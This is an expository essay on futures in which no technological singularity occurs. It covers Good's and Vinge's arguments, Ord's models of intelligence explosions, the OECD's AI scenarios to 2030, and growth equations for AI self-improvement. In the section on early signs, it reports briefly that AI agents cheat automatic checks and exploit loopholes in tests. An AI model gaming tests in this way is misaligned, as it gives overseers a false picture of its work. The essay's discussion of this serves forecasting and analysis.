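# Futures without a technological singularity: stalled AI progress, collapse, and proposed safeguards

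## What the singularity means and what its absence would look like

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which minds greater than human drive technological change and people can no longer foresee where it leads. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He built on an older argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Much forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that something like this will happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge argued that long-term thinking is almost by definition impractical if the singularity comes, but that plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance if it does not.

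### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The older argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who gave an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage. In a footnote, he defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, which is a strong claim but doesn't imply infinite speed. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

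Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form in which people now cite it, and added that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Vinge reprints the central passage. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
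3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, and it was the best they could do, then it can design something better than itself.
4. The successor is better at design in its turn, and the process repeats.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

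Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in the fourth step is only implicit in Good's wording. Much of the argument depends on this repetition, but the steps establish only that each machine can design a better one. They leave open how much better, and how long each round takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better at design, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good requires, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any use of AI to build better AI, deliberately including cases like this one, where the gains shrink towards zero.

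The other weak point is the first step, since perhaps nobody can build an ultraintelligent machine. Good acknowledged that we might have to make do with machines that retrieve information extremely well, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that machines would not be limited in this way, but gave no calculation.

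### Vinge's definition

Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but described more ways it could begin. Besides a superhumanly intelligent computer, he included large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

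Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that history would break. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would be as different from past humans as humans are from the lower animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

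Superhuman minds are essential to Vinge's idea of the singularity. Stan Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. Vinge thought that without greater-than-human intelligence, such progress would lead to a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In 2007 he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

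### Three things the word can mean

The word "singularity" has three meanings, which causes much confusion. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity. If AI capability followed certain growth equations, its curve would reach infinity at a definite date, and Ord calls any such curve "singular growth". He is not sure that anyone working on these models believes AI capability would actually become infinite. They expect actual growth to fall below the curve before then, just as exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve.

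Philosophers tend to use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* starts from Good's argument and uses the term in the "core sense" of an explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything diverges to infinity.

Vinge's sense of the term concerns what people can foresee. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced it to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of some further years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. This unforeseeability depends on the observer, and Vinge accepted that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it.

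AI progress can run away without becoming infinite, though it does become infinite in a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. In the model, computing speed doubles at regular intervals until AI systems take over the research that produces each doubling. Each doubling then makes the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next one takes half the time. If their first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the endless series fits into four years, when speed becomes infinite on paper.

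If factories need three months to make and install new chips, no round can take less time than that. The first four doublings still finish after three years and nine months, but from then on speed doubles every three months. After ten years it has doubled 29 times and is roughly 540 million times its starting value. That is a runaway by any ordinary standard, yet speed is finite on every date. Growth could even keep accelerating, if each round brought a larger gain than the one before, without speed ever becoming infinite. Ord proves that, however large the gains, speed can reach infinity only if the generation time, meaning the time one round of AI improving AI takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. So a proof that AI capability cannot become infinite does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

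The explosion and Vinge's singularity could also each happen without the other. An AI system might redesign itself to run at a thousandth of the cost without becoming more intelligent. Ord notes that several recent models describe this kind of explosion, in efficiency or labour, and leave out intelligence itself. People might find the resulting economy bewildering but still understand the minds at work in it. Superhuman minds could also arrive without an explosion, through many decades of biological or computing research. It is best to use "singularity" only in Vinge's sense and to call the other two by their own names.

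### AI in late 2026, and how people measure it

AI capabilities are advancing fast in late 2026, and AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI. Ord lists systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the basic arithmetic of neural networks), helped write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Leading companies talk increasingly of having AI do more of the design of its successors. The dispute is about whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner or larger, so that progress speeds itself up. AI help might equally just offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case progress would continue without a runaway acceleration.

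A few measures recur in the dispute. Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI systems, is an input, so more of it does not guarantee a better system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by the share that a system gets right. Because there is no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, as Ord points out, researchers score many separate capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so researchers can compare models on one scale even when the easier tests no longer separate them. The time horizon, a measure associated with the testing organisation METR, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time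 on tasks that would take such a person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes.

All of these measure performance on tasks that people can set and grade. Vinge's singularity lies, by definition, partly beyond such tasks, so no score can show when it has arrived, though the scores are more useful for detecting its absence.

### Four ways for the singularity not to happen

In a stall, AI capabilities stop or nearly stop improving, while industry and institutions survive. Vinge described one such scenario in 1993. He suggested that single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed and that the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, or that philosophical arguments against machine minds might be correct. Engineers would then find that they could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, and hardware improvement would level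 off. By 1998 he saw software as the obstacle, and he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large programs.

In steady progress, AI keeps improving, but its own contribution does not make the improvement accelerate without limit. In a deliberate halt, companies or governments choose to stop or slow development. Vinge did not believe a halt would work, because he thought all advances in automation bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument assumes that someone else is able to go ahead, and the number who could depends on what the work costs and who can get the equipment. The last possibility is collapse, the loss of most of the technological base (the industry, energy, skills and records needed to make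 and maintain advanced technology), with or without human extinction.

An observer who looked back from 2036 would have these signs to go by:

| Future | AI capabilities | Compute and research effort | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Flat on new, harder tests as well as old ones | Plentiful at first, with little to show for it; may shrink later | Intact |
| Steady progress | Still rising, without a lasting speed-up beyond what the inputs explain | Growing or level | Intact |
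| Deliberate halt | Flat or slower from a date that matches a decision | Below what developers could afford and obtain | Intact |
| Collapse | Old systems fail and nobody can replace them | Gone, or down to salvage | Broken |

A deep collapse is easy to recognise, but a war or depression that closes chip factories for five years is harder to classify. That judgement should depend on whether the survivors can still rebuild the factories.

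A stall and a halt can look much alike, because both end with flat scores and unspent budgets, but the order of events helps to tell them apart. In the stall that Vinge described in 2007, large software projects fail first, then demand for advanced hardware falls because nobody can exploit it, and then manufacturers slow down, although they have hit no physical barrier. In a halt, people decide to stop while capabilities are still rising. Mixed cases would be hard to classify, because a company with disappointing results has good reason to describe its retreat as prudence, and a government may run a secret programme despite a public ban.

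It is even harder to tell steady progress from the early part of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems improve twice as fast in 2036 as in 2026, but companies spend ten times as much on compute and staff, the extra spending may explain the entire speed-up. An observer needs to know how much improvement a given amount of money and human effort produces, and whether that amount rises as AI systems take over more of the research. Benchmarks can also make progress appear to have stopped when it hasn't, because scores can't rise above 100 per cent even if the systems keep improving.

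### Sequences and delays

The four outcomes can follow one another. A halt may end when governments change, allowing steady progress to resume. Survivors of a collapse may rebuild and return to AI research centuries later. A stall may lead to collapse. Vinge thought that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse in a stalled world, with nuclear arsenals and environmental damage still in place. His scenarios for the very long run (nuclear ruin, a lasting golden age, and repeated disaster and recovery) all begin with a stall. A verdict given in 2036 would therefore describe only one decade, and the next decade might fit a different row of the table.

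Delay is also different from permanent absence. Good's forecast date of 1978 has passed, as has the twentieth century, and Vinge's window closes in 2030. A missed date counts against the forecaster's reasoning about timing, but it weakens the case for the event itself only to the extent that the same reasoning supported both. A claim that the singularity will never happen requires a lasting obstacle: a limit on how capable a mind anyone can build, human extinction, a permanent ban, or disasters that recur each time before civilisation advances far enough. Vinge did not claim permanent absence even for his non-singular futures. He thought it reasonable to expect that the species would become something greater at some point over 20,000 or 50,000 years.

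Steady progress is the least stable of the four because, if it continues long enough without reaching a ceiling, it may itself produce superhuman minds. Vinge allowed for this in 1998 with a "soft takeoff", which he listed beside the hard takeoff and the null case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". Whether a slow arrival would count as a singularity depends on whether people could still follow events, and those who had adjusted year by year might well disagree with those who had not.

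## Scenario exercises from Vinge to the OECD

Much of the writing about futures without a singularity consists of scenarios, which are invented but plausible courses of events, each with its causes and early signs. Vinge presented two sets of them in public talks in 2005 and 2007. Philosophers, governments and think tanks have since written others, and most of the recent ones cover AI up to 2030.

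### Three things that can happen to Moore's law

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised computing specialists to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each, rather than trust a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He admitted that this would not cover every surprise. Three of his four scenarios came from asking whether the exponential growth described by Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips, would collapse, level off or continue.

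"The Machines Stop" is Vinge's collapse scenario. He doubted that bad software alone could cause a collapse, as long as people run many different programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because they are in almost everything and certain parts are so alike that one cause could disable them all. The obvious example was an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics over a wide area. Embedded chips had made ordinary goods very cheap, and he thought people happily ignore a catastrophic risk they can't quantify while the rewards keep growing. One of his suggestions was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilisation, even if they would not save a large number of lives.

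In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, either because hardware engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage complexity beyond a certain limit. Programs become more bloated for less benefit, and enormous projects fail. Vinge offered a half-serious law for this world, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, H, so that E = k log H. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves by a fixed amount, k log 2, in the same period, and it stops improving when hardware does.

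If growth continues long enough, it leads to the singularity. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", doesn't match any of the curves. It requires only a few more years of better hardware and some spectacular and malignant improvements in software.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge returned to the levelling-off case and attributed it to software alone. In this scenario, people never learn to "do the software", so programming remains ordinary engineering, and projects that try to exploit faster machines fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. A summary of the talk mentions billion-dollar projects at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control that had already failed this way. Full automation is the most dangerous kind of project. Vinge noted that human controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each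 other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

Demand for faster chips then falls, and Moore's law ends. Materials science stagnates next, partly because it depends on each new generation of computers. In 2005 Vinge had reversed the order, with research floundering before hardware levelled off. The two versions are compatible because progress in chips and progress in materials science depend on each other.

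Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest. Society ends up with superb audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but no software that can make good use of them. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do advances that depend on it, such as machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Vinge pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was. He saw one possible comfort in "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially. If progress slowed, people might begin to catch up.

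The weakest step in the chain is the fall in demand. One popular use that needed faster chips would sustain demand even if a hundred other projects failed, and the later steps would not follow.

### Vinge's symptoms against the record to late 2026

*Software remains the province of engineers.* This was true in 2007 but is becoming less so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding assistants had spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, and that AI developers routinely used AI tools to write training code. AI systems could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier, but they still did poorly on decisions about a program's overall design.

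The effect on productivity was less clear. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which coding assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26 per cent. In another trial, they improved completion time by 30 per cent. In a further trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent on work they knew well, although the developers believed they had worked faster. All these trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

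*Ambitious projects fail ever more deeply.* The nearest case is GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI withdrew even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as past trends implied. OpenAI had charged $150 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, compared with $10 for the later GPT-5. OpenAI abandoned an expensive project, as in Vinge's story, but the software worked. It cost too much for what it added, and cheaper systems soon outperformed it on many tasks. This single case doesn't show that failures are getting deeper.

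*Large automation projects end in disaster.* Self-driving cars are a fair test because their mistakes can kill people. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the time a car drives without human intervention doubles every 20 months, compared with every seven months for the length of software tasks that AI systems complete. Forecasters cited by Bengio and colleagues expect cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation to still limit deployment in 2030. So far this looks more like slow progress than the disasters Vinge had in mind.

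*Demand for advanced hardware falls.* Demand has risen instead. In late 2025, analysts expected the five highest-spending US technology companies to spend $736 billion on capital investments over 2025 and 2026. The compute used to train leading AI models had more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and computing performance per dollar was still improving by about 30 per cent a year. The current shortages are in the supply of electricity and chip components. Demand could still fall later, and Bengio and colleagues consider uncertainty about future investment a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain.

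In Vinge's scenario, materials research stagnates for lack of new computers, but new computers have kept coming. If materials science is slowing down, it must be for some other reason.

*Databases outgrow the software that could exploit them.* The opposite of this prediction has happened with text, because developers' software can use more good text than people have written. The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train models on collections that approach this size.

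*Strong AI fails to arrive.* By a strict definition, strong AI had still not arrived in late 2025, when AI systems lagged behind people at learning continually from experience and at handling new situations in the physical world. But it would also be missing the year before it arrived, so this symptom can't distinguish Vinge's failed dreams from a singularity that is merely late.

Overall, the record contradicts the first step of the Age of Failed Dreams. Programmers did not learn to manage unlimited complexity by hand, but they increasingly let systems learn from data instead of writing out every rule. Vinge foresaw this change in 2005, when he listed "programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the signs of software near the singularity. He also expected such software to waste huge amounts of computing power and wondered whether anyone should trust it with lives.

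Vinge's logarithmic law has held up better than his symptoms. According to Bengio and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this pattern has held over six orders of magnitude in model size. If the amount is about the same at every step, performance grows with the logarithm of compute. AI could therefore stall if developers can no longer afford or obtain the next tenfold increase, though Vinge described a different route to a stall in 2007.

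### Three paths over a hundred thousand years

Vinge next asked what might follow an Age of Failed Dreams if humanity survived the century. He drew the possible paths on a graph of technology against population, with no time axis, so that it could show the whole human era. According to the summary of his talk, the graph covered the past 50,000 years and the next 50,000. He measured technology by the power of the largest single source that people controlled, and used logarithmic scales for both axes. The curve begins with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes through a billion people and one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches power plants of 13 gigawatts, about 43 million times the starting power. The Black Death is barely visible at this scale. Vinge warned that going very far in either direction would probably be disastrous for civilisation on Earth, because high population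 and great destructive power are both dangerous.

In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by guaranteeing a devastating reply. The deterrent fails one "bad afternoon", the population collapses, survivors fall to a Stone Age life, and humanity dwindles to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, but he pointed out that military planners keep raising what counts as "acceptable damage" and spend enormous resources on making greater destruction possible.

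"The Golden Age" is the hopeful path. Population declines peacefully to around three billion, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and much later both population and power slowly rise again. Vinge was hopeful because he believed that people with information and communication can quickly become wiser than their elites, and that the internet helps them do so. He also wanted research into longer healthy lives, since people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. Such a civilisation could experiment gently with different population sizes over centuries and learn from the results.

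In Vinge's scenario "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate endlessly, and the most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Vinge admitted that we know almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

Vinge found The Wheel of Time much more plausible than The Golden Age. According to the summary, he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios, but he did not rank it against nuclear ruin in his own notes. He gave no numbers, and he still considered the singularity more likely than any other survivable future. His main worry about the alternatives was that humanity has only one history to learn from, which led him to propose self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth.

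### Bostrom's four families

The philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated a more systematic treatment of the same time scale in the year of Vinge's talk. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By posthumanity Bostrom meant a radical change in the human condition, for example in population size, life expectancy or people's control over what they perceive. A society could reach it abruptly, through a singularity, or by slow growth over many centuries, so all four kinds of future are possible without a singularity.

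Vinge's nuclear path falls under extinction and The Wheel of Time under recurrent collapse. Bostrom thought that an endless cycle would need a strangely well-adjusted cause, powerful enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never powerful enough to exterminate the species. If each cycle lasts 2,000 years and has a 5 per cent chance of ending the pattern, through either extinction or lasting success, the chance that the pattern is still going after 50,000 years, as far ahead as Vinge's graph reaches, is 28 per cent. After 200,000 years it is under 1 per cent. Bostrom's argument therefore counts against an endless cycle but leaves Vinge's version fairly plausible over the 50,000 years of his graph.

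Bostrom also doubted that technology would level off for good. He considered three possible causes:

- *Physical law.* He saw no law of nature that would keep humanity near its present level.
- *Difficulty.* A long series of hard steps would only cause delay, as long as people can manage each step. A permanent barrier would require systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately.
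- *Unwillingness.* A decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. People would also have to enforce it without surveillance or mind control so powerful that these changed the human condition themselves.

The argument about difficulty applies directly to the Age of Failed Dreams. Bostrom knew of claims that software had hit a complexity barrier, and of the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that safety mechanisms make complex systems more complex and create new ways for them to fail. He found such arguments problematic. Even if one of them were right about AI, he added, a posthuman condition would be out of reach only if biotechnology and every other route to it also faced an insurmountable barrier.

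This is a good argument against a permanent plateau but a weak one against a stall of fifty or two hundred years. Bostrom's expectation that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability also applies only if research does not effectively cease. In Vinge's story, some of the relevant research stagnates, partly for lack of new generations of computers. Bostrom considered a plateau somewhat more likely than endless collapse, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might choose to preserve the status quo.

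### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

Recent government exercises look only a few years ahead. The OECD scenarios of Hobbs and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues reprint in shorter form, describe four speeds of AI progress up to 2030. For each, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate the 50 per cent time horizon of AI systems on software tasks:

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
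|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Length levels off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft, level since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Length keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the one before | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

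Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so each day in this table lasts 24 hours, and 24 of these days equal 72 eight-hour working days.

In the stall scenario, the methods of 2025 hit fundamental limits. Larger training runs and more powerful reasoning systems bring diminishing returns, developers cannot get enough compute or other inputs, investment drops sharply, or no major new algorithm appears. Hobbs and colleagues add public caution and government policy as possible causes, so their "stall" includes some deliberate halts. AI systems in 2030 would still make factual errors and need people to prompt them in detail and review their work, although businesses would keep finding new uses for them.

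As evidence for this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues cite signs that larger models were already bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. They add that training in reasoning may not carry over well from mathematics and coding to other subjects. However, five years without any useful new algorithm would break with past experience, and disappointing gains are still progress. I find the second objection stronger, but it rules out only a complete stall.

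The stall scenario's four-hour ceiling was low from the start, because GPT-5, released in 2025, could already complete 217-minute software tasks half the time. AI capabilities have continued to rise in 2026, so a stall that begins "soon after 2025" now looks like a missed forecast. A later stall remains possible, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a version in which rapid progress continues to 2027 and then stops.

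The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, though all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The same scenarios appear in two official documents, but this is weak evidence that the scenarios are right, because the groups behind the documents overlap. One of the nine experts interviewed by Hobbs and colleagues chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and six others were among its senior advisers.

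The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Neither set has a main scenario for the collapse that worried Vinge and Bostrom. That is reasonable for planning AI policy over a few years, but it means these exercises cannot show whether collapse is unlikely.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which AI keeps improving but changes society slowly. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies (quoted by the blog irvingwb, 2025), so they do not mean that AI's effects will be small. Their argument, as the legal review site Jotwell explains it, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new language model, innovation turns it into a useful tool for legal research, and diffusion is the slow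 work of getting law firms to use the tool. Most advances in generative AI so far count as invention. In his slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and recommends that governments improve resilience and promote diffusion.

The evidence on how fast AI is being adopted is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Yet medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. People can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but hospitals have to change their procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes, so the number of users is a poor guide to how fast institutions will change.

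*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the gradual path but rejects the word "normal". It argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains. If machines replace brain power as well, it is unclear what people would turn to, and in its view even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. This objection concerns AI's eventual effects, while most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how long those effects will take. Both could be right, since AI might take forty years to spread and still leave people without an economic role.

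Slow adoption of AI in places like hospitals and law firms would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. The companies that do this research build the tools themselves and adopt them early. Slow adoption elsewhere would still delay the social effects and might reduce the revenue that pays for new systems.

### Early signs and missing probabilities

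Scenarios are most useful when they connect a cause to something that people can observe. In Vinge's chain, for example, a long fall in chip orders would be evidence about machine intelligence. Dates also make a scenario easier to check. In the "Plateau" scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, AI agents in 2026 learn to cheat the automatic checks on their work, while US investment stalls. Bengio and colleagues report that models now commonly exploit loopholes in tests, but investment has not stalled. This partial match suggests that a known weakness of AI systems need not stop companies from spending on them.

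Scenarios cannot supply probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues assign none, and the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warns that its scenarios are not predictions. Having four scenarios is no reason to give each a 25 per cent chance. Detail also misleads, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely. If each of four steps in Vinge's chain had a 70 per cent chance of following from the steps before it, the whole chain would have a 24 per cent chance. A stall could still be more likely than that, because other chains lead to the same result.

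Numbers in a scenario can give a false impression of precision. Hobbs and colleagues describe the 10 per cent speed-up in the OECD's accelerating scenario as relatively arbitrary. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The growth is therefore singular, although Hobbs and colleagues stop their extrapolation at tasks of one month. They find that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a speed-up of 30 per cent per doubling, in 2034 with 3 per cent, and in 2037 with none.

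## Mathematical models of self-improvement that accelerates or runs down

Economists have tried to work out what would cause a speed-up like the one in the OECD's accelerating scenario, and when progress would slow instead. They treat AI research as a kind of production that uses researchers and computers to make better software. The result depends on whether AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

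### The standard growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the form that Ord gives, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 or less, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the research staff raises the pace of progress by only 68 per cent. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Statistical studies of industries from farming to semiconductors support a value above zero.

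Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of human researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so they cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to better technology supporting a larger population, which in turn supplied more researchers.

AI could take the place of population growth. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

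dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1. The growth rate then rises as A rises. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth keeps slowing down. Here are two cases in which λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
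| Returns ratio λ/β | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Exponent of A | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 |
| Later doublings | Each takes 19 per cent longer than the last | Each takes 16 per cent less time than the last |
| Long run | A rises for ever, ever more slowly | Infinitely many doublings fit into about 75 months |

In the first case, A doubles six times in ten years, compared with ten times if every doubling took 12 months. Progress runs down even though AI does all the research. Full automation of AI research could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion.

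Researchers can estimate the returns ratio, λ/β, without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, uses this method. Eth and Davidson estimate that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months and conclude that it has probably grown faster than research effort, which implies a ratio above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, so the data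 do not yet show which column of the table is closer to the truth.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

With an exponent above 1, the standard equation always produces singular growth, but Ord shows that this depends on assuming that the rate of improvement is a power of A. If dA/dt is a general function f(A), a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives a total that is either finite or infinite. The total is finite if f(A) is A^1.25 and infinite if f(A) is A log A, although growth in the second case still eventually overtakes every exponential.

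Such a function could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers this plausible but narrow, since growth could leave this zone if researchers duplicated any work or used up the easy ideas.

The zone becomes much wider when a model accounts for the time each round takes. Suppose a round lasts three months and adds A² to A, which starts at 1. After successive rounds A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, at 15 months, about 3.3 million. The matching continuous equation reaches infinity after three months, because it lets each gain produce further gains immediately. But developers have to finish training a system before it can help develop the next one.

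By Ord's theorem, singular growth requires the durations of the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the durations add up to infinity, so A stays finite on every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough for a singularity. Yet the first process would pass any level meaningful to humans within a few years, while the second would grow slowly for decades.

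If each doubling counts as one round, a three-month floor on the generation time changes the accelerating case in the table just as it changed Solomonoff's model. The ninth doubling takes three months, and when it ends, just under five years after the start, A has risen 512-fold. Without the floor, A would become infinite some 16 months later. Instead, it reaches about 16,000 times its starting value by then and goes on doubling every three months, so its growth rate stops rising and stays at four times the initial level.

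Such a floor is likely because feedback loops in AI run at very different speeds. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. Better methods for pretraining, the long first phase of training a model, take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of useful changes quickly if the slow ones make no progress. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs, which would lower the floor, but Ord doubts that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

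### Ceilings

Growth can also stop because there is nothing left to improve. The last part of Ord's paper lists several possible ceilings. Some are limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic process. AI could reach other limits much sooner, such as those of silicon chips, of neural networks as a method, or of training data that lack much of what people know but never write down. Progress might even stop at a limit built into the first system that began to improve itself.

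A ceiling may have almost no visible effect on growth until A comes close to it. The usual S-shaped curve is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where k is the initial proportional growth rate and K is the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is 99 per cent of k when A reaches 1 per cent of K, and 90 per cent of k when A reaches 10 per cent of K. An observer with noisy benchmark data could easily miss this slowdown.

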